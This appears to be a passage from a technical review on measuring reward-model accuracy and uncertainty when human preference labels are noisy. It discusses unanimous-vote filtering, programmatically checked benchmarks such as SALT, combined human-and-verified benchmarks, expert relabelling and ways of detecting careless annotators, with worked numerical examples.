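Another way to get cleaner labels is to collect several votes per pair and discard pairs with a split vote. This removes label mistakes, but it also removes the pairs on which the reward model is most likely to be wrong.

In the earlier example, half the pairs are easy, with a flip rate of 0.05 and a model accuracy of 95%, and half are hard, with a flip rate of 0.272 and a model accuracy of 65%. Now three annotators label 1,000 of these pairs, and the researchers keep only the unanimous ones.

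| | All pairs | Unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 1,000 | 632 |
| Share that are hard | 50% | 32% |
| Wrong majority labels | 9.4% | 1.6% |
| Reward model's true accuracy | 80% | 85% |
| Reward model's genuine errors | 200 | 92 |

After filtering, nearly all the labels are correct, and the measured accuracy would be about 85%. That figure is right for the remaining pairs but too high for the developer's original set. Filtering removed 37% of the pairs and 54% of the genuine errors, which a test of error detection needs most.

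Keeping only the pairs with unanimous votes distorts calibration to the vote share even more than majority voting does. If 70% of people prefer an answer, three voters agree 37% of the time, and when they agree, they favour that answer 93% of the time. A reward model with a correct p of 0.70 would look underconfident by 23 points on the unanimous pairs, compared with 8 points on all pairs with majority labels.

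Testing only on items where annotators agree can also hide real differences between models. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation* trained one language model on majority labels and another on vote shares, then measured how far their predictions were from the votes of 100 people. On the third of items with the most disagreement, the average error (KL divergence) was 0.299 for the model trained on majority labels and 0.167 for the one trained on vote shares. On the third with the least disagreement, the errors were 0.158 and 0.121, so a test restricted to those items would miss most of the benefit of training on vote shares.

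Researchers can make better use of the extra votes by reporting scores for all pairs together and then separately for different levels of agreement. They should sort the pairs by agreement using some of the votes and score the model against the rest, so that the same chance agreement does not affect both steps.

### Answers that a program can check

For some questions, researchers don't need votes. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) introduces SALT, a benchmark in which a program generates each problem together with its single correct answer. The tasks include multiplying matrices, translating DNA sequences and working out what a piece of code returns. The program then checks each part of a language model's answer, such as one entry in a matrix, for an exact match.

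The researchers tested more than 50 language models. Confidence scores often failed to separate correct entries from wrong ones, although they did better on whole lines. Models trained to reason step by step were more accurate than ordinary ones, but their confidence scores were worse at ranking correct parts above wrong ones. Annotators' mistakes can't explain these results because the labels had no noise.

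Amit and colleagues also calculate that when errors and correct predictions are equally common, random mistakes on 10% of labels lower a perfect AUROC to 0.90 on average. This is consistent with the simpler of the two earlier formulas.

Wrong labels do the most damage when they fall on the predictions ranked highest or lowest. In a balanced test, a share s of wrong labels can then shift AUROC by up to 2s, whatever the score's true AUROC, so 10% wrong labels could shift it by as much as 0.20. In an unbalanced test, the shift can exceed 2s. Suppose a reward model gets 800 of 1,000 pairs right, the true AUROC is 0.80, and annotators wrongly reject the model's choice on the 20 correct predictions with the lowest uncertainty. Only 2% of the labels are wrong, but AUROC falls to 0.72.

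SALT tests language models' confidence in their own answers. Researchers could test a reward model in a similar way by pairing a correct matrix with a copy that has one wrong entry. The label would be certain, but the pair might not resemble those a reward model scores in use. The results also may not apply to other material. Amit and colleagues found that the ranking of confidence scores on SALT agreed much better with the ranking on AIME, a mathematics competition, than with the ranking on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions.

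### Combining votes with verified answers

*Preference Proxy Evaluations* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a reward-model benchmark built from both kinds of label. One part has 16,038 preference pairs labelled by 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models. The other has 2,555 prompts from existing tests of mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following, with 32 answers to each. Programs or answer keys determine which answers are correct. The wrong answers are real mistakes by language models, so pairs of correct and wrong answers are more natural than pairs made by deliberately altering answers.

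Length helps predict which answer people choose but not which is correct, so the two parts can favor different methods. On difficult prompts, a baseline that judges answers by length matched 59.8% of users' votes, slightly more than the 59.3% for Nemotron-4-340B, a large reward model. On verified answers, the baseline's average accuracy was 46% and Nemotron's was 61%.

Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train copies of the same language model and collected 12,190 votes on the results. A reward model's accuracy on human preferences predicted the trained model's popularity better than its accuracy on verified answers did. Adjusting popularity for style slightly reduced this advantage but did not change the correlations for verified answers.

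This is weaker support for preference labels than it seems. The votes on the trained models also came from Chatbot Arena, so any bias among its users would affect both the test and the outcome. With only nine reward models, the correlations are also imprecise. The highest correlation for accuracy was 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 0.96.

The same combination of human votes and verified answers would be useful for testing uncertainty, though that was not the benchmark's main purpose. If an uncertainty score does well on human votes but poorly on verified answers, where no labels are disputed, it may be detecting disputed pairs instead of the reward model's mistakes.

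A program can confirm that a proof is valid or that code passes its tests, but not that a reader can follow the proof or that another programmer would want to maintain the code. It also can't judge matters of taste. A reward model could have excellent uncertainty estimates for arithmetic and poor ones for poetry, so testing it on matters of taste still requires people's votes.

### Relabelling the right pairs

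When a test relies on ordinary annotators, experts can relabel a random sample of the pairs to estimate the flip rate and check whether mistakes are more common on hard pairs, on long answers or where the reward model is also wrong. The experts should not see the original label or the model's choice, which could influence them. If two experts disagree on a pair, the original label may not have been a mistake.

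Relabeling only the observed errors makes the reward model look better than it is. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, a model with a true accuracy of 80% had 297 observed errors, of which 129 were label mistakes. Experts who recheck those 297 pairs would correct all 129 mistakes, which raises measured accuracy from 70.3% to 83.2%. But they would not see the 32 genuine errors that wrong labels had hidden among the apparently correct predictions.

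Repairing a benchmark in this way also gives an advantage to the model whose errors the experts checked. Suppose a second reward model is also right on 80% of pairs and makes its mistakes independently. It scores 78.1% on the repaired labels, so the first model appears to lead by 5.1 points, although the two are equally accurate.

To avoid the problem, the experts could relabel 100 random observed errors and 100 random predictions that count as correct, and the researchers could weight each result by the size of its group. In the example, this estimates the model's true accuracy with a standard error of about 2.2 points, compared with 2.8 for 200 pairs drawn at random from the whole test.

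### Monitoring annotators

Developers can also try to catch careless annotators while they work. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model an annotator who reads some pairs carefully and picks at random on the rest. They ask how many pairs a company must check to tell a fully careful annotator from one who is careful on only 80% or 90% of pairs.

Checking annotators against an expert takes many pairs, because even careful annotators sometimes disagree with the expert. If a careful annotator agrees with the expert on 73% of pairs, one who guesses on a fifth of the pairs still agrees on 68.4%. Telling the two apart with reasonable confidence takes nearly 400 checked pairs. Liu and colleagues calculated that even the best possible test would need about 100 to 500 pairs per annotator on three of four preference datasets. The fourth, Skywork, needed far fewer because most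 of its pairs had a clear winner.

One proposal is to show annotators some pairs twice and check whether their choices match. If careful annotators repeat their choice 95% of the time, an annotator who guesses on a fifth of pairs but is otherwise careful will repeat theirs 86% of the time, and about 60 repeated pairs are enough to detect the difference.

The advantage of repeated pairs depends on how consistent careful people are. If they repeat only 68% of their choices, as the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did, an annotator who guesses on a fifth of pairs would repeat 64.4%. Telling that annotator from a careful one would take nearly 700 repeated pairs, more than the comparison with an expert requires. Repeated pairs also can't reveal a consistent bias, because an annotator who always picks the longer answer without reading either would repeat every choice.
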